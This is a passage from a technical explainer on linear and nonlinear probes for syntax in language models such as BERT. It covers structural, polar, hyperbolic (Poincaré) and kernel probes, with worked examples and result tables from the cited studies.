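BERT's hidden states here have 768 dimensions, so 7 dimensions are under 1% of the space. The control tasks, which use arbitrary labels, show that this isn't simply because 45 tags fit easily into a few dimensions. The exception is the task of finding the word each word depends on. Hernandez and Andreas suspect its control is too easy because it has only three possible answers. In some layers they also found smaller subspaces inside the larger ones, such as one for distinguishing kinds of nouns within the part-of-speech subspace.

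The number of dimensions is a more reliable finding than an angle, because an invertible change of coordinates can rotate and stretch a subspace but can't change its dimension. The number still depends on the probe, however. Linear probes did slightly worse in the compressed spaces, which suggests that the neural networks relied partly on curved arrangements. The result also doesn't show that the rest of the hidden state lacks the information, since several subspaces might work equally well.

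### Some coordinates are not arbitrary

Hernandez and Andreas also tested whether a few individual coordinates of the hidden states were enough. They removed coordinates one at a time, always choosing the one that mattered least, and needed to keep more than half. They didn't retrain the probe after each removal, so this overstates the number required, but the property wasn't concentrated in a few coordinates.

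Inside the feedforward step, however, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron's value separately, so one can't mix neurons together and expect the network to behave as before. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that these neurons are mostly understandable one by one. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B that counted positive and negative activations separately, roughly 90% had one main job and about 7% had two related ones. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

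Other evidence supports this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, which researchers train for that purpose. Shone and Dunlap (Anthropic, November 2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the hidden state. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it promotes the token "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

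Researchers still disagree about how far the simple picture extends. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, meaning only a few matter for any one token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated that paper's sparsity test on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to keep predictions nearly unchanged fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token grew about twentyfold.

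These findings don't establish what an angle between two probes means, because neurons are not the coordinates of the hidden states that probes take as input. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the hidden state. A layer usually has more neurons than the hidden state has coordinates, and the neurons' vectors need not be perpendicular.

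Ordinary length has a special role in Llama and Qwen models, which rescale each hidden state by dividing it by its root mean square, a quantity proportional to its length. The surrounding matrices could compensate for a rotation of all the hidden states, but not exactly for a stretch along one direction, because that changes the lengths of different hidden states by different factors. This is some reason to prefer ordinary angles to those from an arbitrary inner product, but a limited one, since dividing by length doesn't involve comparing the directions of two features.

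We can also use neurons to study a probe's direction without measuring any angle. If a neuron with activation z adds the vector zv to the hidden state, it changes the score of a probe with weight vector w by z(w·v), which is the same in every coordinate system. Ranking neurons by their contributions would show which ones raise the score, and the inputs that activate them could reveal whether the probe is detecting the intended property or something else, such as the source of the text.

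## How can a probe recover a whole tree from distances between hidden states?

The probes described so far predict one label or number at a time, but the grammar of a sentence connects all of its words. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "Dogs chase small cats", "chase" is the root, "Dogs" and "cats" depend on "chase", and "small" depends on "cats".

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested whether hidden states contain the whole tree. The method uses tree distance, the number of edges on the path between two words. For example, "dogs" and "small" are three edges apart. The distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, because the linked words are exactly those at distance 1. A probe that predicts these distances from hidden states can therefore recover the tree.

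### The structural probe

The structural probe consists of a matrix B, which maps each hidden state h to a new point Bh. The predicted tree distance between words i and j is the squared distance between their points:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training looks for the B that minimises the average error over all pairs of words in each training sentence s:

Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

Here d(i, j) is the tree distance and |s| is the number of words. Dividing by |s|² stops long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating.

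This is a restricted quadratic probe, not a linear probe in the sense used so far, because squaring multiplies coordinates together even though B is linear. Like Lee and Kondor's probe, it keeps its form under any invertible affine map. If h′ = Gh + c, replacing B with BG⁻¹ gives the same distances.

The predicted distances are rarely whole numbers, so Hewitt and Manning convert them into a tree by finding the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One method is to keep adding the shortest remaining link, skipping any that would close a loop. Suppose the probe predicts these distances:

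| Pair | Tree distance | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| small, cats | 1 | 0.8 |
| Dogs, chase | 1 | 1.2 |
| chase, cats | 1 | 1.4 |
| chase, small | 2 | 1.9 |
| Dogs, cats | 2 | 2.3 |
| Dogs, small | 3 | 3.1 |

The method adds the first three links and stops, since all four words are now connected. The UUAS, the percentage of true edges that the probe recovers, is 100%. If the prediction for "chase" and "small" had been 1.3, the method would have linked those two words and then skipped the link between "chase" and "cats", and the UUAS would have been 67%.

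Distances don't show which word in a linked pair depends on the other. To find the direction, Hewitt and Manning train a separate depth probe, with its own matrix B, so that ‖Bh‖² matches the number of edges between a word and the root. The word with the smallest predicted depth is the root, and in each linked pair the deeper word is the dependent.

They trained these probes on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences with grammatical annotations, and tested them on held-out sentences:

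| Input to the probe | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: link each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's starting word vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Starting vectors after one random layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

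The distance correlation is the Spearman correlation between true and predicted distances. Linking each word to the next already recovers nearly half the edges, so a UUAS of 50% would barely beat that baseline. The random layer is the most useful comparison, and BERT-large beats it by about 23 points. Depth is partly a property of individual words. The starting vectors alone identify the root in over half the sentences, presumably because the root is usually a verb.

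Hewitt and Manning also limited the rank of B by giving it only k rows, so the new points have k coordinates. UUAS stopped improving once k reached 64 or 128, although the hidden states have 768 or 1,024 coordinates. This happened at about the same rank for all three models.

### Why the distance is squared

Squared distances gave better results than unsquared ones, but Hewitt and Manning didn't know why. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) found a mathematical reason in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. For example, in a tree with a centre C and three leaves, X, Y and Z, each leaf is 1 edge from the centre and 2 edges from each of the other leaves.

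Plain distances in flat space can't match this tree, however many dimensions the space has. If they did, the route from X through C to Y would have length 1 + 1 = 2, the same as the straight line from X to Y, so C would be the midpoint of X and Y. For the same reason, C would be the midpoint of X and Z. Y and Z would then be the same point, but they should be 2 apart.

Squared distances can match the tree exactly. If the centre C is at (0, 0, 0) and the leaves are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the squared distance from C to each leaf is 1, and the squared distance between any two leaves is 1² + 1² = 2.

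Any tree can be laid out so that the squared distance between two words equals the number of edges between them. The root sits at the origin, each edge has its own perpendicular axis, and each remaining word sits one unit from its parent along the axis of the edge that joins them. The path between two words m edges apart then consists of m perpendicular steps of length 1, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between them is m. A tree with n nodes has n − 1 edges and therefore needs at most n − 1 dimensions. Coenen and colleagues also prove that for any power of the distance below 2, some tree can't be matched exactly, so 2 is the smallest power that works for all trees.

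A model wouldn't need to set these axes in advance. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so it could place each word by adding a random step to its parent's position. If the steps come from a normal distribution in 1,024 dimensions and have an average squared length of 1, the squared distance between words four edges apart averages 4, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. (The formula printed in Coenen and colleagues' paper gives a smaller standard deviation, but 0.18 follows from the paper's definition.) They found that BERT's trees looked similar to such random ones when drawn in two dimensions. A network could therefore build such trees by simple local steps, but the similarity doesn't show that BERT does.

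BERT's trees also differ systematically from the ideal. The average squared length of an edge should be 1, but it ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation. Coenen and colleagues suggest that BERT may represent something quantitative about syntax that dependency trees leave out. Another possible explanation is that the probe fits some relations better than others.

### One map for all sentences

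Finding a matrix B that works for one sentence would not be a discovery, because every tree has an exact arrangement of this kind. If a sentence has 25 words and each hidden state has 1,024 numbers, subtracting the first word's hidden state from the other 24 normally gives 24 linearly independent vectors. A linear map can send independent vectors anywhere, so some B will arrange the words into any tree we choose, including a wrong one. A single B could do this for about 42 such sentences before it ran out of independent directions.

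Hewitt and Manning found that one B works approximately for all sentences, including new ones. They trained each probe on nearly 40,000 sentences, far too many for B to fit each one separately, and the scores above come from sentences not used in that training. After the mapping, the step from a word to the word it depends on must therefore have roughly the right length, whatever the words or sentence. The comparison with the random layer indicates that much of this regularity comes from training the language model.

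The result shows that the hidden states contain a subspace in which squared distances approximate tree distances. This is a narrower claim than "BERT arranges its hidden states as trees", because the probe learned from the labels which parts of the hidden states to keep and how much to stretch them, and the remaining dimensions may have nothing to do with syntax.

### Adding the type and direction of each link

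Distances can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", because both animals are one edge from the verb in each sentence. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) introduced a polar probe that also uses direction. The distance between two words shows whether they are linked, and the direction from one to the other shows how.

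The polar probe again uses a single matrix B. For each pair of linked words, it computes the edge vector B(hᵢ − hⱼ). The training loss has two parts. One is the structural probe's loss, and the other compares pairs of edges, taken from any sentences, by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

(cosine − 1)² for edges of the same type, and (cosine − 0)² for edges of different types

The researchers therefore train the probe to make all subject edges parallel to each other and perpendicular to all object edges. To classify a new edge, they compare it with the average vector for each type and choose the type with the largest cosine, ignoring the sign. The sign then shows which of the two words is the dependent.

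Diego-Simón and colleagues trained polar probes on BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, using English sentences from the web. They measured how well the cosine between two edges shows whether they are of the same type. The AUROC was 0.95 for the polar probe, 0.74 for the structural probe and 0.80 for the raw hidden states. At layer 16, the best layer in each model, the polar probe got the link, type and direction all correct for 70.2% of edges in BERT-large, 60.6% in Mistral and 62.9% in Llama. The probe worked best on Llama with 128 dimensions. UUAS was about the same as for the structural probe, so learning the types neither helped nor harmed tree recovery.

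The score of 0.80 for raw hidden states suggests that much of the information about types comes from word classes. Nouns tend to have similar hidden states, and so do determiners such as "the", so subtracting a determiner's hidden state from a noun's gives a similar vector in any sentence. Telling subjects from objects is a better test, because both usually link a noun to a verb. The polar probe gives subjects and objects different directions.

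On a model with random weights, the polar probe's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. This is surprisingly low, because linear probes tagged parts of speech well even on random versions of ELMo, and word classes should help to identify edge types. The polar probe's training may have failed on the random model for some other reason, so this comparison probably exaggerates how much of the probe's performance is due to the language model's training.

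The two parts of the loss also conflict. For squared distances to match a tree exactly, all the edges in a sentence must be perpendicular, but the polar probe is trained to make edges of the same type parallel. In "big red car", both adjectives depend on "car" in the same way. If their edges point in the same direction, the three words lie on a line with "car" at one end, and the spanning tree links the adjectives to each other. A probe with perfect angles would recover the wrong tree for this phrase, so a real probe has to compromise between angles and distances.

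Other variants of the structural probe use curved space or kernels, and H-probes look for trees of reasoning steps instead of words.

### Is the probe just a parser?

Software that predicts dependency trees, called a parser, also learns from annotated sentences. Hewitt and Manning argued that their probe couldn't simply learn to parse, because it did badly on ELMo's starting word vectors. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, questioned whether there was any real difference. They kept the matrix B and trained it with a standard loss for parsers:

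(total length of the true tree's edges) − (total length of the minimum spanning tree)

This loss is zero when the true tree is the minimum spanning tree, and positive when some other tree is shorter. It only requires linked words to be nearer than the alternatives, so in the earlier example, the distance between "Dogs" and "small" could be 3 or 300 without affecting the loss.

On the last layer of multilingual BERT, the parser had a higher UUAS than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, including English, where it led by 11.1 points. The structural probe had a higher distance correlation in all nine. When the researchers converted both sets of predictions into trees and measured distance by counting the edges between words, the average difference in correlation shrank to 0.0006.

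Hall Maudslay and colleagues conclude that probes need not be designed differently from parsers, except for some limit on complexity, and they tentatively prefer UUAS as the measure. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023), a later paper on how a transformer could parse, likewise describes probes and supervised models as mathematically equivalent but with different goals.

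Neither probe discovers by itself that sentences are trees, because both are trained on annotated trees. The spanning tree method would produce a tree even from random distances. One reviewer objected that a loss built around trees can't show whether the probe discovered them by itself, and Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe learns from the same trees, converted into distances. They are right, since the trees and the distances can each be calculated from the other. Both probes can show how well a matrix of this form recovers the annotated trees from one set of hidden states compared with another.

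The choice between the structural probe and the parser should depend on the claim being tested. The parser is better for finding out how many grammatical links a linear map can make readable, and its higher UUAS shows that the structural probe misses some of them. The parser's loss doesn't test the stronger claim that distances across the whole tree match distances between hidden states.

### Trees made of nonsense words

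A probe could also predict the tree from the meanings of words. Dogs often chase cats, so a probe might link "dogs" to "chase" without using the sentence's grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested this in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, where they had a suitable substitute, with invented words that fit English spelling and grammar. For example, "The dog barks" might become "The drell snoafs". The correct trees stayed the same. They trained the probes on normal sentences and tested them on both normal and altered ones.

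With the parser's loss, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, though BERT still beat a baseline of static embeddings and word positions by 20.4 points. For the structural probe, the paper reports only distance correlations. BERT's lead over a baseline that always predicts the most common tree for a sentence of that length fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

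Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning, and that researchers shouldn't cite them as evidence about syntax alone. They don't conclude that the models lack syntax, because the probes weren't trained on nonsense words, and they say a fair test of the models would train them on such words too. The language models had presumably not seen most of these words either, so their hidden states may have been unusual for reasons unrelated to meaning. But familiar combinations of words can't easily explain BERT's remaining lead.

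The paper also warns that undirected, unlabeled trees simplify syntax. A five-word sentence has 5³ = 125 possible trees, and some are much more common than others. Adding directions and 36 types of link raises the number to over a billion, so it is harder to score well by guessing common shapes. The polar probe's scores for complete edges are therefore a more demanding measure than UUAS.

### What newer studies find

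In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), Agarwal, Jian and colleagues trained structural probes on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2. For most models, UUAS was highest in the first half of the layers. But models with a higher UUAS weren't reliably better at preferring the grammatical sentence in BLiMP's pairs. UUAS explained only about 5% of the variation between models in this task, and the relationship was not statistically significant. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of interpretability research on syntax, agrees that successful probing alone doesn't reliably measure how well a model represents syntax.

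Part of the reason may be that the probes themselves make mistakes. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) found that structural and polar probes are strongly biased towards linking nearby words. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", placing three words between the subject and the verb lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe produced more wrong trees than correct ones, typically by linking the verb to "cat" as well as "mouse".

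These sentences are easy for people, and a 7-billion-parameter model can probably parse them. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training data are between adjacent words, which could have given the probes this bias. They also suggest that the models may store syntax in a way that a linear map distorts, or may make some of the errors themselves. Accuracy varied little with how predictable the words were. This is compatible with the results on nonsense words, because an unexpected real word still has a familiar meaning and grammatical class.

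Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues calculated the share of edges the probe recovered for each of 42 grammatical relations (*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, 2026). In BERT-base, the probe did best on relations such as fixed expressions and the "was" in passives like "was eaten". It did badly on links between clauses, such as that between "left" and "rained" in "She left because it rained". These clauses were about as common as passives, so frequency doesn't explain the difference.

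Two things predicted most of the variation: how far apart the words tend to be, and how varied the heads are. (A head is the word that another word depends on.) Vigneaux and colleagues measure the variety of heads with a version of entropy that takes similarity into account:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is how often word x is the head, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of words x and y, from 0 to 1. If a relation has two equally common heads, H is 1 bit when they are unrelated, 0.42 bits when their similarity is 0.5, and 0 when they are identical. H, together with the average and spread of the word distances, explained 74% of the variance between relations. The pattern held in all five main models, the largest being GPT-J with 6 billion parameters, but not in a model trained on sentences with shuffled words.

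Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of varied heads as a limit on how abstractly the models represent syntax. It could also be a limit of the probe, because a single matrix has to work for every head, which is harder when the heads have very different hidden states. Coenen and colleagues found that in BERT-large, passives and fixed expressions had some of the longest edges and adverbial clauses some of the shortest. The probe for BERT-base nevertheless recovers passives and fixed expressions best and adverbial clauses worst. This is possible because a long edge still belongs to the spanning tree if the edges that could replace it are longer.

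Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, asked whether the distances contain anything that the training labels don't. They trained structural probes on 13 models, including Google's Gemma 3 with up to 27 billion parameters and Qwen3 with up to 14 billion, both from 2025. They then compared questions in which the second subject and its verb are always one edge apart:

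| Question | Tree distance | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|
| What did she see *him eat*? | 1 | Baseline |
| What did she expect *him* to *eat*? | 1 | Longer |
| What did she think *he ate*? | 1 | Shorter |

All 13 models showed this pattern at most layers. The changes were modest, roughly 0.1 to 0.3 against baseline distances of around 2 to 3. Chen and Chin explain the pattern with phases, units that Noam Chomsky's theory uses to describe how sentences are built. In their account, "he ate" belongs to a complete clause that holds the two words together, while "him to eat" does not.

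The pattern alone has a simpler explanation. The "to" puts an extra word between the subject and the verb, and probes are biased towards nearby words. "He ate" is also a typical subject and verb, whereas "him" is usually an object. To rule this out, Chen and Chin replaced the main verb's hidden state with one from another question, such as using the hidden state for "think" in the question with "expect", and left the words unchanged. They predicted that this would move the second subject closer to its verb and further from "what", and that the reverse swap would do the opposite. All four changes went as predicted in 8 of the 13 models.

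In those models, the words between and around the subject and verb can't fully explain the distances, because those words stayed the same after the swap. The evidence for phases is weaker. "Think" usually comes before a new subject and "expect" often comes before an object, so the swap may only have changed how the model represented the pronoun. Many theories of grammar would also predict that change.

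## What do probes that measure distance in curved space find?

The structural probe works in flat space and squares its distances, because unsquared distances in flat space can't match the distances in even a three-leaf tree. Another solution is to leave the distances unsquared and change the space, usually to hyperbolic space, where distances can come close to those in a tree.

### Why trees fit hyperbolic space

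A circle of radius r on a flat plane has a circumference of 2πr. On a sphere, which has positive curvature, the circumference is smaller. In the hyperbolic plane, which has the same negative curvature everywhere, it is larger. At a curvature of −1 it equals 2π sinh r, where sinh r = (eʳ − e⁻ʳ)/2, so it grows roughly exponentially with r. A circle of radius 6 has a circumference of about 38 in the flat plane and about 1,267 in the hyperbolic one. The number of nodes in a tree can also grow exponentially with distance from the root. If every node has two children, there are 2 nodes one step from the root, 4 at two steps and 64 at six.

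Distances become more tree-like too. Suppose two points lie at distances a and b from the origin, in directions at right angles to each other. In flat space, Pythagoras' theorem gives the distance c between them. At curvature −1, the corresponding rule is

cosh c = cosh a × cosh b

where cosh x = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2. In a tree whose branches meet at the origin, the only path between the points runs through the origin, so their distance is a + b.

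| Distance of both points from the origin | Flat | Hyperbolic | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.83 | 3.34 | 4 |
| 6 | 8.49 | 11.31 | 12 |

The flat distance is always 71% of the tree distance, while the hyperbolic distance rises from 84% to 94% of it. The shortest path between two far-out points in hyperbolic space bends towards the origin, much as a path between two branches must pass through the fork. However far out the points are, this path is at most 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) shorter than the route through the origin.

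The tree has to be large for this to help, because small regions of hyperbolic space are nearly flat. If both points are only 1 from the origin, the hyperbolic distance between them is 1.51, which is closer to the flat distance of 1.41 than to the tree distance of 2.

Nickel and Kiela (2017) represented the nouns of WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a dog is a kind of mammal, as points in hyperbolic and flat spaces. According to the survey *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (2025), a hyperbolic space with very few dimensions captured the hierarchy of nouns better than a flat one with 200.

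It's less clear that sentences need the extra room. *Hyperbolic Embedding for Finding Syntax in BERT* (Auyespek, Mach and Assylbekov, 2021) expresses the crowding of flat space as an inequality. A tree that splits in two at every node has 2ᵏ nodes at depth k, and this number exceeds the volume of a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 2k once 2ᵏ > (2k)ᵈ. This happens from a depth of 9 in two dimensions, but only from a depth of 665 in 64 dimensions, a typical rank for a structural probe. No ordinary sentence has a tree that deep, so crowding should matter mainly for probes with very few dimensions.

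Squared distances in flat space can also match the distances between nodes in a tree, and Coenen and colleagues suggest using them as a general alternative to hyperbolic methods for representing trees. But an exact match needs a new perpendicular direction for every edge.

### The Poincaré probe, step by step

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) built a hyperbolic version of the structural probe in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*. It uses the Poincaré ball, which represents all of hyperbolic space inside an ordinary ball of radius 1. A step near the edge of the ball covers far more hyperbolic distance than a step of the same apparent length near the centre.

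The probe first applies a linear map P to each hidden state h, which gives a vector v = Ph with 64 coordinates. The exponential map then moves v into the ball:

exp₀(v) = tanh(‖v‖) v/‖v‖

This keeps the direction of v and shrinks its length to below 1. A vector of length 1 lands 0.762 from the centre, and a vector of length 3 lands 0.995 from the centre. The hyperbolic distances from the centre to these points are 2 and 6, as in the example above.

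The probe then applies a second matrix, Q, using a hyperbolic version of matrix multiplication. Chen and colleagues call this step theoretically redundant and include it to keep training numerically stable. It is redundant because applying Q after the exponential map gives the same point as exp₀(QPh), so a single matrix could replace both P and Q.

The distance between two of the resulting points, x and y, is

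d(x, y) = arcosh(1 + 2‖x − y‖² / ((1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²)))

where arcosh is the inverse of cosh. The denominator shrinks towards zero near the edge of the ball, which makes distances there very large. Training then minimises the same loss as for the structural probe, with d² in place of the squared flat distance. A separate depth probe matches the squared distance from the centre to a word's depth in the tree.

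Chen and colleagues squared the distance because Hewitt and Manning had done so, but squaring has a different effect in curved space. Suppose the root is at the centre and two words are each six edges from it, on separate branches. Their squared distances from the centre should be 6, and the squared distance between them should be 12. If the angle between them were 90 degrees, the squared distance would be 17.8, which is too large. An angle of 57 degrees gives 12. A space of limited dimension has room for many more directions at least 57 degrees apart than at least 90 degrees apart, so the curvature could help a low-rank probe to separate branches.

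### Higher scores, mostly where there is syntax to find

Chen and colleagues trained the probe on the Penn Treebank, the newspaper sentences that Hewitt and Manning had used, and compared it with the flat probe:

| Input to the probe | UUAS, flat (%) | UUAS, Poincaré (%) | Distance correlation, flat | Distance correlation, Poincaré |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo's starting word vectors | 26.8 | 25.8 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
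| Word order only | 48.9 | 45.7 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 79.8 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 85.1 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

On BERT-base, the Poincaré probe missed about a fifth fewer edges than the flat one. It also found the root in 91.3% of sentences, up from 88.0% with the flat probe. It used about 53,000 trainable parameters, compared with about 590,000 for a flat probe that keeps all 768 dimensions.

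Chen and colleagues give the first two rows as much weight as the others. They argue that a good probe is sensitive, meaning it scores high when the hidden states contain syntax and low when they don't. They reason that if the Poincaré probe were just a better parser, it would also beat the flat probe on the starting word vectors, but it did slightly worse. They conclude that the flat probe may underestimate how much BERT represents about syntax.

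Chen and colleagues' evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A single matrix can't build a tree from the starting word vectors in any geometry, because those vectors don't depend on the sentence. Hewitt and Manning's comparison, which adds one random layer on top of these vectors, would have been a harder test, since the flat probe recovered 59.8% of edges from it. Chen and colleagues don't report that comparison. Their word-order result also depends on how the probes are trained. When a single probe of each kind was trained for both distance and depth, the Poincaré probe scored 45.1% on word order and the flat probe 43.4%.

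In another experiment, they let each probe parse by putting a small recurrent network, which reads the words in order, in front of it. On the starting word vectors, the flat probe's UUAS rose from 20.1% to 68.4%, and the Poincaré probe's from 19.3% to 74.1%. The recurrent network had to learn the trees from the training labels here, so curvature can raise the score even when the probe supplies the syntax. On ELMo's first layer, however, the flat version did slightly better, with 87.8% against 87.4%.

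The advantage over the flat probe also varied in ways that suit the theory:

- **Rank.** It was largest at low ranks. Both probes stopped improving at a rank of about 64.
- **Sentence length.** The Poincaré probe did better on longer sentences. It also recovered more of the grammatical links that tend to join distant words, and the lengths of its predicted edges were closer to the true ones.
- **Curvature.** The best value was about −1. As Chen and colleagues moved the curvature towards 0, the scores approached those of the flat probe, as they should, because at 0 the two probes are the same.

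They think the geometry of BERT's syntax may be more like a Poincaré ball than like flat space, but they say they "cannot conclude" that it is hyperbolic.

The same paper also uses the probe for sentiment. It places one point for "positive" and one for "negative" in the ball and classifies a film review by how far its words lie from each. When the two points were learned in training, the curved probe reached 84.2% accuracy on layer 10 of BERT-base and the flat probe reached 83.5%. When the researchers fixed the points in advance, the flat probe fell to 79.1% and the curved one rose to 84.5%. Chen and colleagues see this as strong evidence that BERT encodes sentiment in some special geometric way. But the fixed points were 2 apart in flat space and 4 apart in the ball. The distance between the points limits how much any one word can count towards one side, so the flat probe's lower accuracy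 may be due to the closer spacing rather than the lack of curvature.

### Without squaring, the edge scores level out

If hyperbolic distances are already tree-like, the squaring should be unnecessary. Auyespek and colleagues tested this on BERT with three ways of moving vectors into the ball: the exponential map and two simpler formulas. They used English sentences from Universal Dependencies, a project that annotates many languages using one scheme.

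The best UUAS was 79.17% for the flat structural probe and between 78.51% and 78.82% for the three hyperbolic ones. The distance correlation was higher in hyperbolic space, at about 0.84 compared with 0.81. The two new formulas beat the flat probe in low dimensions, but the results became increasingly similar above 16 dimensions, as expected from the argument about crowding.

Auyespek and colleagues rightly point out that their distances are easier to interpret, since a predicted distance of 3 means three edges without any squaring. Their correlations support their conclusion that hyperbolic space fits trees better than flat space does, but their edge scores don't. Chen and colleagues' gain of about four points in UUAS may depend on squaring the hyperbolic distance, but the two studies used different sentences, so we can't be sure.

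### A kernel that levels distances off

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, changed the distances in a different way. They asked why a linear map should be able to recover syntax at all, and wanted a nonlinear probe that was no larger than the linear one.

They used kernels. A kernel κ(x, y) measures the similarity of two vectors, and equals their inner product after some mapping φ into another space. That space can have infinitely many dimensions, but nobody has to compute φ, because the kernel alone gives the distance:

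‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² = κ(x, x) − 2κ(x, y) + κ(y, y)

If κ(x, y) is the ordinary inner product of Bx and By, this is Hewitt and Manning's probe. The kernel that worked best was the radial basis function, or RBF:

κ(x, y) = exp(−‖Bx − By‖²/2σ²)

Every vector has a similarity of 1 with itself, so the squared distance between two words becomes

d² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²/2σ²)

The matrix B is still the only trainable part, so the number of parameters is unchanged. Since the exponential is always above 0, d² is always below 2. φ maps every word to a point on a sphere of radius 1, and the angle between any two words, measured from the centre, is always less than a right angle.

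With σ = 1, flat squared distances of 1, 3 and 10 become 0.79, 1.55 and 1.99. Hyperbolic space stretches large distances, whereas this kernel compresses them. The probe can't place two words three edges apart at a distance of 3, however well it is trained. (White and colleagues print their training loss with d instead of d², which would lower the ceiling to 1.41.)

Because of this ceiling, distant pairs of words have little influence on B, and training mostly adjusts neighbouring words. If training stretches B by 1%, the squared distance of 10 changes ten times as much as the squared distance of 1 in the flat probe, but only about a ninth as much in the kernel probe. UUAS depends on the close pairs, while the distance correlation counts all pairs.

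White and colleagues tested the probe on the last layer of multilingual BERT in six languages from Universal Dependencies:

| Language | UUAS, linear (%) | UUAS, RBF (%) | Distance correlation, linear | Distance correlation, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.39 | 60.99 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| English | 57.96 | 62.77 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.90 | 63.08 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.63 | 71.87 | 0.703 | 0.692 |
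| Tamil | 48.52 | 56.96 | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.87 | 61.67 | 0.678 | 0.684 |

UUAS rose by a statistically significant amount in all six languages, but the distance correlation fell in English, Finnish and Korean. Other nonlinear kernels didn't help consistently. A polynomial kernel beat the linear probe only in English and Tamil, and a sigmoid kernel did worse in every language. White and colleagues therefore look for an explanation in the RBF kernel itself.

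They point out that it resembles BERT's attention step, where the weight that one word gives another is proportional to

exp((Khᵢ)·(Qhⱼ)/√d)

Here K and Q are matrices that BERT has learned, and d is the number of coordinates they produce. If all the vectors Bh have length 1, then ‖Bx − By‖² = 2 − 2(Bx)·(By), and the RBF kernel takes the same form with B in place of both K and Q. White and colleagues conclude that BERT may encode at least part of its syntax nonlinearly, in a form that suits attention, though they describe the link to attention as speculation. Attention uses two different matrices, so one word can attend strongly to another without the reverse, whereas the distance between two words is the same in both directions. The last layer's hidden states also never enter another attention step, but White and colleagues argue that they should resemble those of earlier layers because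 each layer mostly passes on what it receives.

The kernel improved UUAS only because it led training to a different matrix. For a given matrix B, the kernel distance between two words grows whenever the flat distance does, so both distances put all pairs of words in the same order. The spanning tree and the rank correlation depend only on that order, so using the kernel probe's trained matrix in the flat probe would leave both scores exactly the same. Like the kernel probe, Hall Maudslay and colleagues' parser ignores exactly how far apart distant words are, and it beat the structural probe by 11.1 points in English on the same layer of the same model without using a kernel.

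### A follow-up with a different kernel

Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, tried to repeat White and colleagues' experiment but couldn't work out how the original probe computed distances. They designed their own version, which applies a nonlinear function to each word's vector separately and then measures the distance between the results. For the RBF probe, they give the function as

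φ(Bh) = exp(−‖Bh‖²/2σ²)

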